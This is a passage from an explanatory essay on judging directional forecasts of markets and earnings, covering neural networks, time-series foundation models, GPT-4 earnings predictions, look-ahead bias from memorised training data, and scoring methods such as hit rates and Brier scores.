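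An opportunity like this gives reason to question the assumption that the expected return is constant. If investors demand more for taking more risk, the expected return should be higher when volatility is high. If it rises in exact proportion to volatility, μ/σ stays the same and so does the chance of a rise. For example, with a mean of 0.3% at 2% volatility and 1.2% at 8%, the market would rise 56% of the time in both cases. Volatility would then not help predict direction, even though the average return was predictable.

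## Neural networks on currencies and shares: small edges in large samples

Neural networks can pick up more complicated patterns in past prices than most of the models described so far. Giles, Lawrence and Tsoi tested one on five exchange rates in *Noisy Time Series Prediction using Symbolic Representation* (1996). The network predicted the next day's direction correctly 52.9% of the time. When they dropped the cases in which it had low confidence, the hit rate rose to about 60%.

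A 1998 patent, *Method and apparatus for foreign exchange rate time series prediction and classification*, describes what appears to be the same method. It uses daily changes in the exchange rate instead of its level, because a network trained only on rates in one range does badly outside it. A logarithm shrinks the extreme changes. One network then sorts each short run of recent changes into one of a few types, perhaps only three, which removes detail that is mostly noise. A second network, which retains information from earlier inputs, uses the sequence of types to estimate the chance of a rise and, separately, the chance of a fall. The researchers could translate the trained network into simple rules, including familiar ones such as following a trend.

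Networks trained on price levels can still fail to predict direction. *Measuring the quality and efficiency of AI-generated codes for financial markets prediction* describes networks that forecast three share indexes with hit rates of only 49% to 51%. Their forecasts mostly repeat the previous day's price, so they stay close to the actual level and look excellent on a chart.

By the formula used earlier for stock-market commentators, a test needs about 1,800 independent calls to have an 80% chance of telling 52.9% accuracy from 50%. Forecasts of five exchange rates would not supply five independent calls a day if all the rates were against the dollar, because news about the US economy would move all of them.

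### Dropping the uncertain cases

Selective prediction means making a forecast only when confidence is high. The patent's method measures confidence by multiplying the larger of the network's two outputs by the gap between them. Outputs of 0.55 and 0.45 give a confidence of 0.055, while outputs of 0.80 and 0.20 give 0.48.

The two error rates limit how many cases Giles and his colleagues could have kept. If the dropped cases were no better than coin tosses and the rest had a hit rate of 60%, then the share kept, k, must satisfy:

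0.60 × k + 0.50 × (1 − k) = 0.529

This gives k = 29%. Keeping more than that would mean the network did worse than chance on the dropped cases. Keeping 29% would strengthen the evidence of skill, because it would remove the calls that were no better than chance and leave the informative ones. If less than about 8% were kept, the 60% would be weaker evidence than the original 52.9%, because so few calls would remain.

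A recent test shows how quickly the number of calls falls. *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction* (Chen, 2026) used several machine-learning methods to predict whether SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, would close above or below its previous close. The test covered the 800 trading days up to March 15, 2024, and each forecast used a model trained only on earlier days. The table shows the results for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, with Wilson intervals that I added.

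| Smallest predicted move | Days | Hit rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 799 | 58.4% | 55% to 62% |
| 0.5% | 420 | 61.9% | 57% to 66% |
| 1% | 154 | 72.7% | 65% to 79% |
| 1.5% | 54 | 79.6% | 67% to 88% |
| 2% | 20 | 90.0% | 70% to 97% |
| 3.5% | 3 | 100.0% | 44% to 100% |

The rise from 58% to 73% is too large to be luck. After that, the true hit rate might not improve further, since 73% lies inside every later interval. Anyone who picked the 2% cutoff after seeing this table could advertise a 90% hit rate based on 20 days.

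The models' inputs also included the fund's opening price on the day they were predicting, which made the direction easier to predict. If the fund opens 1% below yesterday's close and the rest of the day's move has a standard deviation of 1%, it will close lower than yesterday 84% of the time. The models may often have predicted a large move just because a large move had already happened overnight.

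The best hit rate in the test, 71.1%, came from logistic regression, a simpler method that predicts direction without first forecasting a price. Chen compared the methods with always predicting "up" (52.6%) and repeating yesterday's direction (50.3%). A better benchmark would predict "up" whenever the fund opens above its last close. By the arcsine formula, this rule would also score 71% if overnight moves made up 38% of the variance of daily changes, which is plausible. As with oil prices, a trader needs to measure the change from a different starting price, because someone who buys just after the opening makes money only if the fund closes above the opening price.

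### Rises and falls

Chen gives enough detail to reconstruct the two-by-two tables for the three tree-based methods.

| | Rises called | Falls called | Hit rate | Kuipers score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 219 of 420 | 270 of 379 | 61.2% | 0.23 |
| XGBoost | 182 of 420 | 285 of 379 | 58.4% | 0.19 |
| LightGBM | 105 of 420 | 317 of 379 | 52.8% | 0.09 |
| Always "up" | 420 of 420 | 0 of 379 | 52.6% | 0.00 |

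LightGBM's Pesaran–Timmermann statistic is 3.0, which is strong evidence that its predictions were related to the outcomes. Its hit rate barely reflects this. It was right on only two more days than the constant call, because it predicted a fall on 79% of days in a period when the fund rose slightly more often than it fell.

Looking only at falls would be just as misleading. LightGBM correctly predicted 84% of them, but the fund fell on 50.2% of the days when the model predicted a fall, compared with 47.4% of all days.

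All three methods tended to predict "down", probably because they forecast the price itself. Decision trees forecast by grouping similar past cases, so they have difficulty predicting a price higher than any in their training data, and the fund reached many record highs during the test.

### Eighteen million forecasts

Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) ran a much larger test in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, updated in November 2026. They studied models that developers had trained on large collections of time series from many fields, in the hope that what the models learned would carry over to new data. The main ones were Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM.

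The main test used 18.14 million daily observations of about 10,000 US shares from 2001 to 2023. Each model received only a share's past returns and predicted its next-day return minus the interest rate on safe debt. Rahimikia and colleagues tested the models as released, the same models after further training on US share returns, and smaller versions trained from scratch on those returns. They retrained the smaller versions every year on earlier data only, so the training data could not include the outcomes being predicted. They compared all of these with conventional methods such as CatBoost, another decision-tree method.

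| | Hit rate with 5 days of past returns | Hit rate with 512 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos, as released | 48.70% | 51.01% |
| Chronos, trained further | 49.97% | 50.27% |
| Chronos, trained from scratch | 50.40% | 51.36% |
| TimesFM, as released | 48.34% | 49.82% |
| TimesFM, trained further | 48.93% | 49.97% |
| TimesFM, trained from scratch | 49.88% | 51.12% |
| CatBoost | 50.94% | 51.16% |

With 512 days of returns, training from scratch on financial data improved the hit rate by 0.35 percentage points for Chronos and 1.3 points for TimesFM, even though the new versions were less than a tenth of the size. Further training of the released Chronos made it worse.

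These hit rates, like any others, should be compared with the score from always making the same call. Rahimikia and colleagues count a return as "up" only if it beats the interest rate, so a day when the price doesn't change counts as "down". If 48.5% of the returns were "up", always saying "down" would score 51.5%, more than any model in the table.

They therefore also scored rises and falls separately. One of their measures, the F1 score for a direction, is twice the number of correct calls in that direction, divided by the same figure plus the total number of mistakes. For CatBoost with 512 days of returns, the average of the two F1 scores was 0.49. If rises and falls were equally common, a model with the same hit rate that was equally good at predicting both would average 0.51. The lower score would fit a model that was right about 30% of the time on moves in one direction and 72% of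 the time in the other, an imbalance that the hit rate alone would not show.

### Shares that move together

The 18.14 million calls are not independent. On a day when the whole market falls, a model that predicted a rise for most shares will be wrong thousands of times for the same reason. If the calls were independent, the standard error of the hit rate would be about 0.01 percentage points, and even a hit rate of 50.1% would be overwhelming evidence that the model does better than a coin toss.

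Suppose there are N calls in total, with m shares on each day, and the correlation between the results of two calls on the same day is ρ. Then:

effective sample size = N ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

The test covered about 5,800 trading days, with an average of roughly 3,100 shares a day. The table shows the 95% interval around a hit rate of 51% for several possible values of ρ, assuming that different days are independent.

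| ρ | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,140,000 | 50.98% to 51.02% |
| 0.01 | 560,000 | 50.9% to 51.1% |
| 0.05 | 115,000 | 50.7% to 51.3% |
| 0.10 | 58,000 | 50.6% to 51.4% |
| 1 | 5,800 | 49.7% to 52.3% |

A correlation (ρ) of 0.10 makes the interval about 18 times as wide as it would be for independent calls. Doubling the number of shares a day at the same ρ would barely narrow it. The effective sample size would still be about 58,000, because it can't exceed the number of days divided by ρ.

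To see where a value like 0.10 might come from, suppose two shares' daily returns have a correlation of 0.3. By the arcsine formula, they move in the same direction about 60% of the time, so the correlation between their directions is 2 × 0.60 − 1, or about 0.2. Suppose also that a model makes the same call for both shares 75% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the calls. If the model has no skill, then:

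ρ = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

As with runs over time, clustering is a problem only when both the calls and the outcomes cluster.

We can avoid estimating ρ by calculating a separate hit rate for each day and treating the days as the observations. If ρ is 0.10, the daily hit rates have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, and dividing by √5,800 gives a standard error of 0.21 percentage points. When Rahimikia and colleagues compared the size of two models' errors, they similarly averaged the difference across shares for each day before testing it. Comparing models on the same days also removes some of the noise they share, so 51.36% and 51.16% may be distinguishable even though the intervals above overlap.

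### What a 51% hit rate is worth

Suppose a share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2.5%, so the average move, up or down, is about 2%. If mistakes are equally likely on large and small moves, someone who is right 51% of the time gains an average of 2% × (0.51 − 0.49) = 0.04% a day, or about 10% a year. A trading cost of 0.04% a day would cancel this gain. With one share, the gain would also be hard to distinguish from noise, because the yearly standard deviation is about 40%, but spreading the money over hundreds of shares removes much of that noise.

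Rahimikia and colleagues simulated a portfolio that each day bought the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and bet against the tenth with the lowest. These are the results for forecasts made from 512 days of past returns, before costs and after a charge of 0.20% a day.

| | Hit rate | Yearly return before costs | Sharpe ratio before costs | Sharpe ratio after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
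| CatBoost | 51.16% | 47% | 6.39 | −0.47 |
| Chronos, from scratch | 51.36% | 37% | 5.42 | −2.00 |
| TimesFM, from scratch | 51.12% | 30% | 3.61 | −2.43 |
| TimesFM, from scratch with more data | 51.16% | 50% | 7.62 | −0.07 |

The extra data in the last row were share returns from other countries and figures on company characteristics. They raised the TimesFM hit rate by only 0.04 percentage points but more than doubled the model's Sharpe ratio. Chronos had the highest hit rate in the table, yet CatBoost earned more. The hit rate counts every share equally, while the portfolio depends on which shares have the highest and lowest forecasts. Leitch and Tanner's link between direction and profit may therefore be less useful when an investor can choose among thousands of shares.

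Investors might not be able to get a Sharpe ratio above 6, which would be extraordinary, because most of the profit came from small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade. With CatBoost, the portfolio returned 126% a year among the smallest quarter of companies, with a hit rate of 52.4%, and 1.4% a year among the largest quarter, with a hit rate of 50.9%.

CatBoost's portfolio gained an average of 0.19% a day before costs, so a daily charge of 0.20% turned the profit into a slight loss. The charge is harsh because it applies every day to every holding, even those the investor keeps. With charges of 0.11% a day for large companies and 0.21% for small ones, CatBoost's Sharpe ratio was 0.16. The best model in this comparison, a version of TimesFM with artificial series added to its training data, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.71.

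Results for all types of model also weakened towards the end of the test period. *Profitability of Machine Learning Models in Forecasting the S&P 500 Index* found a similar decline in the results of daily forecasts. Before trading costs, the best of its fifteen models beat the market by up to 24% a year from 1970 to 1987 but by only 9% from 1988 to 2024.

### A claim of 82%

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Volatility-informed SPY forecasting*, report a hit rate of 82% for daily forecasts of the S&P 500 fund. They used an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, and trained it with an emphasis on changes between consecutive prices, which is a sensible way to keep it from just repeating yesterday's price. But 82% is so far above the other results in this section that it needs a careful audit.

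The paper's abstract does not give the number of test days, but it mentions trading simulations of one and three months, or about 21 and 63 trading days. A coin flipped each day would get at least 17 of 21 days right 0.4% of the time. If the researchers had tried about 190 unrelated models on those 21 days, there would be an even chance that at least one would do that well by luck. The abstract compares the network with an ordinary LSTM and a model that predicts direction directly, but the count of models should include every version anyone tried on the test days. Over 63 days, luck would be a very implausible explanation for 52 correct calls, given any realistic number of versions.

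The next check is whether the profits match the hit rate. Suppose the fund's daily returns have a standard deviation of 0.8%, so the average move is about 0.64%. If mistakes are no more common on days with large moves, a hit rate of 82% earns:

0.64% × (0.82 − 0.18) = 0.41% a day

That would be about 9% in one month and 29% in three, and would nearly triple an investor's money in a year. Cao and colleagues describe their simulated gains as consistent. If the gains were much smaller, either the wrong forecasts fell on the days with the largest price changes, or the 82% measured something a trader could not use.

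I think the score is so high most likely because some of the inputs contained part of the answer. In Chen's test, the opening price may have been enough to produce a hit rate of 71%. A forecaster with no skill would score 82% by the arcsine formula if 71% of the variance of the day's change were already known. The day's high and low would reveal even more than its opening price, and so would an average that included later prices.

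*Hybrid Neural-Classical Correction for Frozen Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes good precautions against this kind of look-ahead bias. It forecasts share returns between 9:30 and 10:30 a.m. using only data from before 9:30, and all the test days come after the training days. To put the shares on a common scale, it estimates each share's volatility from the training days alone. This step is easy to get wrong. For example, rescaling a price series by its highest and lowest values over the whole period can give the network information about how far prices will go during the test.

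Cao and colleagues designed their network for periods of normal volatility and used the ratio of copper to gold prices in turbulent ones. The rule for telling these periods apart must also use only earlier data. Choosing calm days with hindsight could raise the hit rate a little, but it could not plausibly explain a one-day rate of 82%.

None of this shows that the 82% is wrong, but the researchers could now check it simply by running the unchanged model on new data. The paper appeared in August 2025, and more than 300 trading days have passed since then. Over 300 days, a model with 82% accuracy would get about 246 right, compared with about 150 for tossing a coin.

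## Language models predicting company earnings: when the forecaster may know the answer

Even when researchers keep later information out of a language model's inputs, the text it was trained on may describe the outcome it is asked to forecast. A well-known test of GPT-4 on company earnings shows how hard it is to rule this out.

In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) gave GPT-4 companies' accounts and asked whether earnings per share would rise or fall the following year. Their sample had 150,678 sets of annual accounts from 15,401 companies, for fiscal years 1968 to 2021. Each set contained two years of balance sheets, which list what a company owns and owes, and three years of income statements. All had the same layout, with no company names or dates.

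In the main prompt, the researchers told GPT-4 to work through the accounts as a financial analyst would. It had to describe notable changes, calculate and interpret financial ratios, and then predict the direction of earnings. In a simpler prompt, they asked only for the prediction. They could compare GPT-4 with the median forecast of at least three human analysts in 39,533 cases.

| Forecast | Hit rate |
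|---|---|
| Same direction as last year | 49.11% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 52.33% |
| Analysts, within one month of the accounts | 52.71% |
| Always "up" | about 55.5% |
| Analysts, after up to three months | 55.95% |
| Analysts, after four to six months | 56.58% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step prompt | 60.35% |

GPT-4 beat the first-month analysts by 7.6 percentage points, but always predicting "up" would have beaten them too. GPT-4's lead over that benchmark was just under 5 points. On the full sample, its accuracy was 60.31%, about the same as that of a neural network the researchers trained specifically to predict earnings (60.45%).

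The full-sample figures are enough to reconstruct GPT-4's two-by-two table, shown here per 1,000 cases.

| | Earnings rose | Earnings fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 said "up" | 344 | 186 | 530 |
| GPT-4 said "down" | 211 | 259 | 470 |
| Total | 555 | 445 | 1,000 |

GPT-4's Kuipers score is 0.20, so its calls were related to the outcomes and didn't just favour the more common direction. But the evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. With 39,533 independent cases, a relationship this strong would give a Pesaran–Timmermann statistic of about 40. The statistic for GPT-4's calls was 2.99 in a regression that adjusts for year and industry and allows errors to be correlated within industries. Either adjusting for year and industry removed much of the relationship or the cases were far from independent.

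### A study with the opposite result

Another study used GPT-4 as a stand-in for sell-side analysts, who work for brokerages and publish forecasts for their clients. GPT-4 read companies' earnings press releases. The direction implied by its numerical forecasts was right 49.3% of the time, and the direction it gave when asked outright was right 47.7% of the time. The analysts were right 71.1% of the time.

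GPT-4's lower score is not very surprising. Kim and colleagues also got only 52.33% with the simple prompt, so the step-by-step instructions added 8 points. The choice of years matters too, since their hit rate for fiscal 2021 was only 54.36%. A press release also differs from a standard set of accounts because the company chooses what to emphasise.

The analysts' scores differ by 18 points, which makes them harder to reconcile. Timing explains little of the gap. The analysts in Kim and colleagues' study gained only 4 points when they had up to six months of extra news, and even the most accurate fifth scored only 56.75% in the first month.

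The definition of earnings is another possible explanation. Analysts usually forecast "street" earnings, which leave out items such as one-off costs, while Kim and colleagues scored the analysts' forecasts against earnings under official accounting rules. But the two measures move in the same direction about 90% of the time, and the analysts were slightly less accurate when scored on street earnings.

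The definition of a rise could matter more. Kim and colleagues compared one full year with the next. If a rise is instead measured from the previous quarter, some changes are easy to predict. A toy shop makes most of its profit before Christmas, so its earnings will probably fall in the next quarter. The base rate could also differ. If earnings rose in 70% of the cases in a sample, an accuracy of 71.1% would be hardly better than always predicting a rise.

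The two sets of GPT-4 scores are fairly compatible, but the claim that GPT-4 beats analysts is much less secure because it depends on an unusually low hit rate for the analysts, even lower than the rate from always predicting the same direction.

There is also reason for caution about the whole paper. Nikolaev withdrew its latest version from the preprint server in February 2025. The European Money and Finance Forum has temporarily withdrawn a policy brief by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev on the same work, at the author's request, so that it can be revised. In October 2025 Nikolaev withdrew a different paper by the same three researchers, *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023), because a co-author had tried and failed to replicate key results. It is unclear whether the earnings paper had a similar problem, so an independent replication of the 60% figure would be more useful than any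 further analysis of the published figures.

### Did GPT-4 remember the answers?

Look-ahead bias inflates a score when the forecaster has information from after the forecast date. A company's accounts for 1995 don't include its 1996 earnings, but GPT-4's training text included decades of later reporting. If GPT-4 could recognise the company and the year, it might recall what happened next.

Kim and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the company and year from a set of accounts alone. They showed it 10,000 sets and asked for the ten most likely company names and the most likely year. The right name was among the ten 0.07% of the time, about the same as for ten random picks from 15,401 names. GPT-4 nearly always gave the same ten names, including Tesla, Facebook and Amazon. It got the year right 2.95% of the time, and almost always guessed 2019, 2020 or 2021. A smaller test with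 the step-by-step prompt had similar results.

This makes outright recognition unlikely, though a model could still associate certain figures with a later rise without being able to identify the company. The timing of GPT-4's mistakes is further evidence against recall. Its accuracy dropped sharply in 1974, 2008–2009 and 2020, when recessions or the pandemic disrupted many companies' earnings. If it had identified accounts as coming from 2007 and used training data about the financial crisis, it should have predicted more falls.

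The best check was to test GPT-4 on a year after its training data ended. It used accounts for 2022 to predict whether earnings would rise or fall in 2023, which companies reported in early 2024. It was right 58.96% of the time, close to its average of 58.01% over the previous ten years. The neural network scored 59.10% on the same test.

Even this test depended on knowing when the training data ended. OpenAI's documentation originally listed the model's cutoff as April 2023, but a later version had data up to December 2023, by which time most companies would have reported three of the year's four quarters. The researchers repeated the test with a version that had a confirmed April cutoff and got similar results.

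The 58.96% also needs a base rate. From the definition of the F1 score in the previous section, we can work out that:

share of actual rises + share of predicted rises = (1 − hit rate) ÷ (1 − F1)

GPT-4's F1 score for 2023 was 63.91%. Combined with its accuracy of about 59%, this implies that the share of cases where it predicted a rise and the share where earnings rose add up to 114%. If GPT-4 predicted rises 53% of the time, as it did in the full sample, then earnings rose in 61% of cases and always predicting a rise would have done better. If earnings rose in the usual 55.5% of cases, GPT-4 beat always predicting a rise by 3.5 points. So although the test is decent evidence that the score did not come from memory, it is poor evidence of skill.

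Other work gives more reason to doubt models' performance on periods before their knowledge cutoff. Bradford Levy's *Caution Ahead* concludes that much of AI models' apparent superiority at accounting and finance tasks comes from artefacts of the modelling process. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (2026) shows that the bias can enter through an intermediate step. GPT rated how much competition companies faced, and the researchers used the ratings to predict next-quarter earnings. Telling GPT what the ratings were for made them better predictors, but only before its knowledge cutoff. If knowing the purpose had helped GPT analyse competition, the ratings should have improved after the cutoff too.

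### Measuring what a model recalls

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a test that asks for the outcome and supplies no evidence. The prompt gives a company's name, its stock-market ticker and a date, and asks if the share price went up or down that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Before it produces a word, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers can read off the probabilities of these three answers. Their measure, lookahead propensity, is:

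LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A LAP near 1 means the model commits to a direction, and a LAP near 0 means it answers "unknown". For example, Kodak announced on July 28, 2020 that it would receive a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose about 318% in the next day's trading. Given only the company, the ticker and the date of the jump, Meta's Llama 3.3 model put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999. If the model predicts a rise when tested on the Kodak headline, its correct answer is therefore no evidence that it can interpret news.

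A high LAP shows that the model has a memory of the outcome, or at least answers as if it had one, but not that the memory affects its forecasts. To test for that, Gao and colleagues had the model label headlines as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price, and estimated:

next-day return = β₁ × label + β₂ × LAP + β₃ × (label × LAP) + error

If β₃ is positive, the labels predict returns better when the model is more likely to recall the outcome. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* used 91,357 headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023, according to its slides. On average, a label one step higher, such as good instead of neutral, went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. A LAP one standard deviation higher increased that difference by 0.067 points, or about a third.

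The pattern was similar but weaker when the model read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and predicted investment spending two quarters ahead. In this case, a one-standard-deviation rise in LAP increased the effect by about 12%.

β₃ could also be positive because the days a model remembers are likely to be days of big news, like Kodak's, when prices move a lot. A correct label would then go with a larger return even if the model had inferred the label from the headline. Gao and colleagues found that β₃ was indistinguishable from zero in 2024, after the model's training data ended. But that sample had only 7,568 headlines, and LAP was close to zero throughout, so there was very little variation from which to estimate β₃.

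Two other results are more convincing. LAP collapsed right after the cutoff, so it seems to measure exposure during training. And the model's P(up) − P(down), produced without any headline, predicted returns before the cutoff with a t-statistic of 3.53.

The method works best for forecasts that name the company and the date. Kim and colleagues withheld both from GPT-4, so a LAP query about a named company would show what the model could recall, but not whether it did so when given the anonymous accounts.

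### Removing the memory

Training a large model again on older text would solve the problem, but it costs too much and there may not be enough old text. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias in LLMs*, proposed adjusting the large model's output with two much smaller models. They train one small model on the material to forget, such as news from after 2010, and the other on material to keep. For each possible next word, the probability becomes:

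adjusted probability ∝ P × (q ÷ p)^α

Here P is the large model's probability, p is the "forget" model's and q is the "keep" model's. The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose the large model gives a rise in earnings a probability of 90%, partly from memory. The "forget" model gives it 80% and the "keep" model 50%. With α = 1, the results are:

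up: 0.90 × (0.50 ÷ 0.80) = 0.5625

down: 0.10 × (0.50 ÷ 0.20) = 0.25

After scaling, the probability of a rise is 0.5625 ÷ 0.8125, or 69%. With α = 2 it would be 36%, reversing the predicted direction. This is a problem for anyone measuring hit rates, because the right α is the one that reproduces a model without the memory, and people use the method because no such model exists.

Merchant and Levy tried the method on Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used two 4-billion-parameter versions for the correction, which adds about 30% to the computing needed for each word. They chose company takeovers that the large model had memorised, and trained the small models to make it forget half of them. With the correction, the large model reproduced significantly fewer of the deals when asked to suggest takeover targets. Its score on a general-knowledge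 test hardly changed.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to choose airline shares and reduced the influence of reports from 2014 to 2016 on its choices. This removed old impressions, not the knowledge of later events that causes look-ahead bias. Neither experiment measured how often the corrected model gets the direction of earnings right. The method is also sensitive to wording. If the small models are likely to answer in a different format from the large one, the correction can be mostly noise.

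### Questions about the future

The cleanest test is to record a model's forecast before anyone knows the outcome. Then it doesn't matter what was in the training data or whether the developer reported the training cutoff correctly, and a model with web access can't look up the answer.

Such a test would be slow for yearly earnings. If the results of any two forecasts in the same year have a correlation of only 0.01, one year provides at most the equivalent of 100 independent forecasts, however many companies the test includes. Distinguishing a true hit rate of 60% from the 55.5% achieved by always predicting the same direction takes about 750 independent forecasts, or more than seven years. GPT-4 is already far behind the strongest models, and any current model would be too by the end of the test.

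ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting ability, uses a wider range of questions and doesn't have to wait a year for every answer. A program generates many of the questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics. A typical question asks whether a series will be higher on a given future date than it is now, which is a purely directional forecast. New questions can replace old ones indefinitely, so a model can't have learned the answers. But questions about different shares still aren't independent.

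### Scoring probabilities

Forecasters in ForecastBench give the probability of a rise instead of answering "up" or "down", partly because some series are much more predictable than others. Consumer prices are almost certain to be higher in a year, while an exchange rate is nearly as likely to fall as to rise. A hit rate gives the same credit for a correct call on either one, and it treats a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%.

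The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the series rises and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose forecasters E and F each answer the same ten questions and get the same seven right. E always gives its predicted direction a probability of 70%, and F always gives 95%.

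E: (7 × 0.30² + 3 × 0.70²) ÷ 10 = 0.21

F: (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) ÷ 10 = 0.27

Both have a hit rate of 70%, but F does worse than someone who says 50% every time, because the three confident mistakes add so much to F's Brier score. A forecaster can also improve their Brier score by knowing which questions are hard. Suppose G makes the same ten calls, giving 95% on five questions and 55% on the other five. If G gets all of the first five right and two of the others, the score is 0.13.

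Exaggerating doesn't help. If the true chance of a rise is p and the forecaster states s, the expected score is:

p × (1 − s)² + (1 − p) × s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)²

The first term on the right is unavoidable uncertainty. The second is zero only when the forecaster states the true chance. The absolute-error score in the section on stock returns lacks this property.

The same calculation makes GPT-4's 60% accuracy on company earnings look more modest. When it predicted a rise, earnings rose in 344 of 530 cases, or 65%. When it predicted a fall, they still rose in 211 of 470, or 45%. Using these two rates as probability forecasts would give a Brier score of 0.237, which is 4% better than the 0.247 from forecasting the base rate of 55.5% every time. An investor who wanted to hold a share whenever the chance of higher earnings was above 40% would hold it after either prediction, so GPT-4's forecasts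 would not change the decision.
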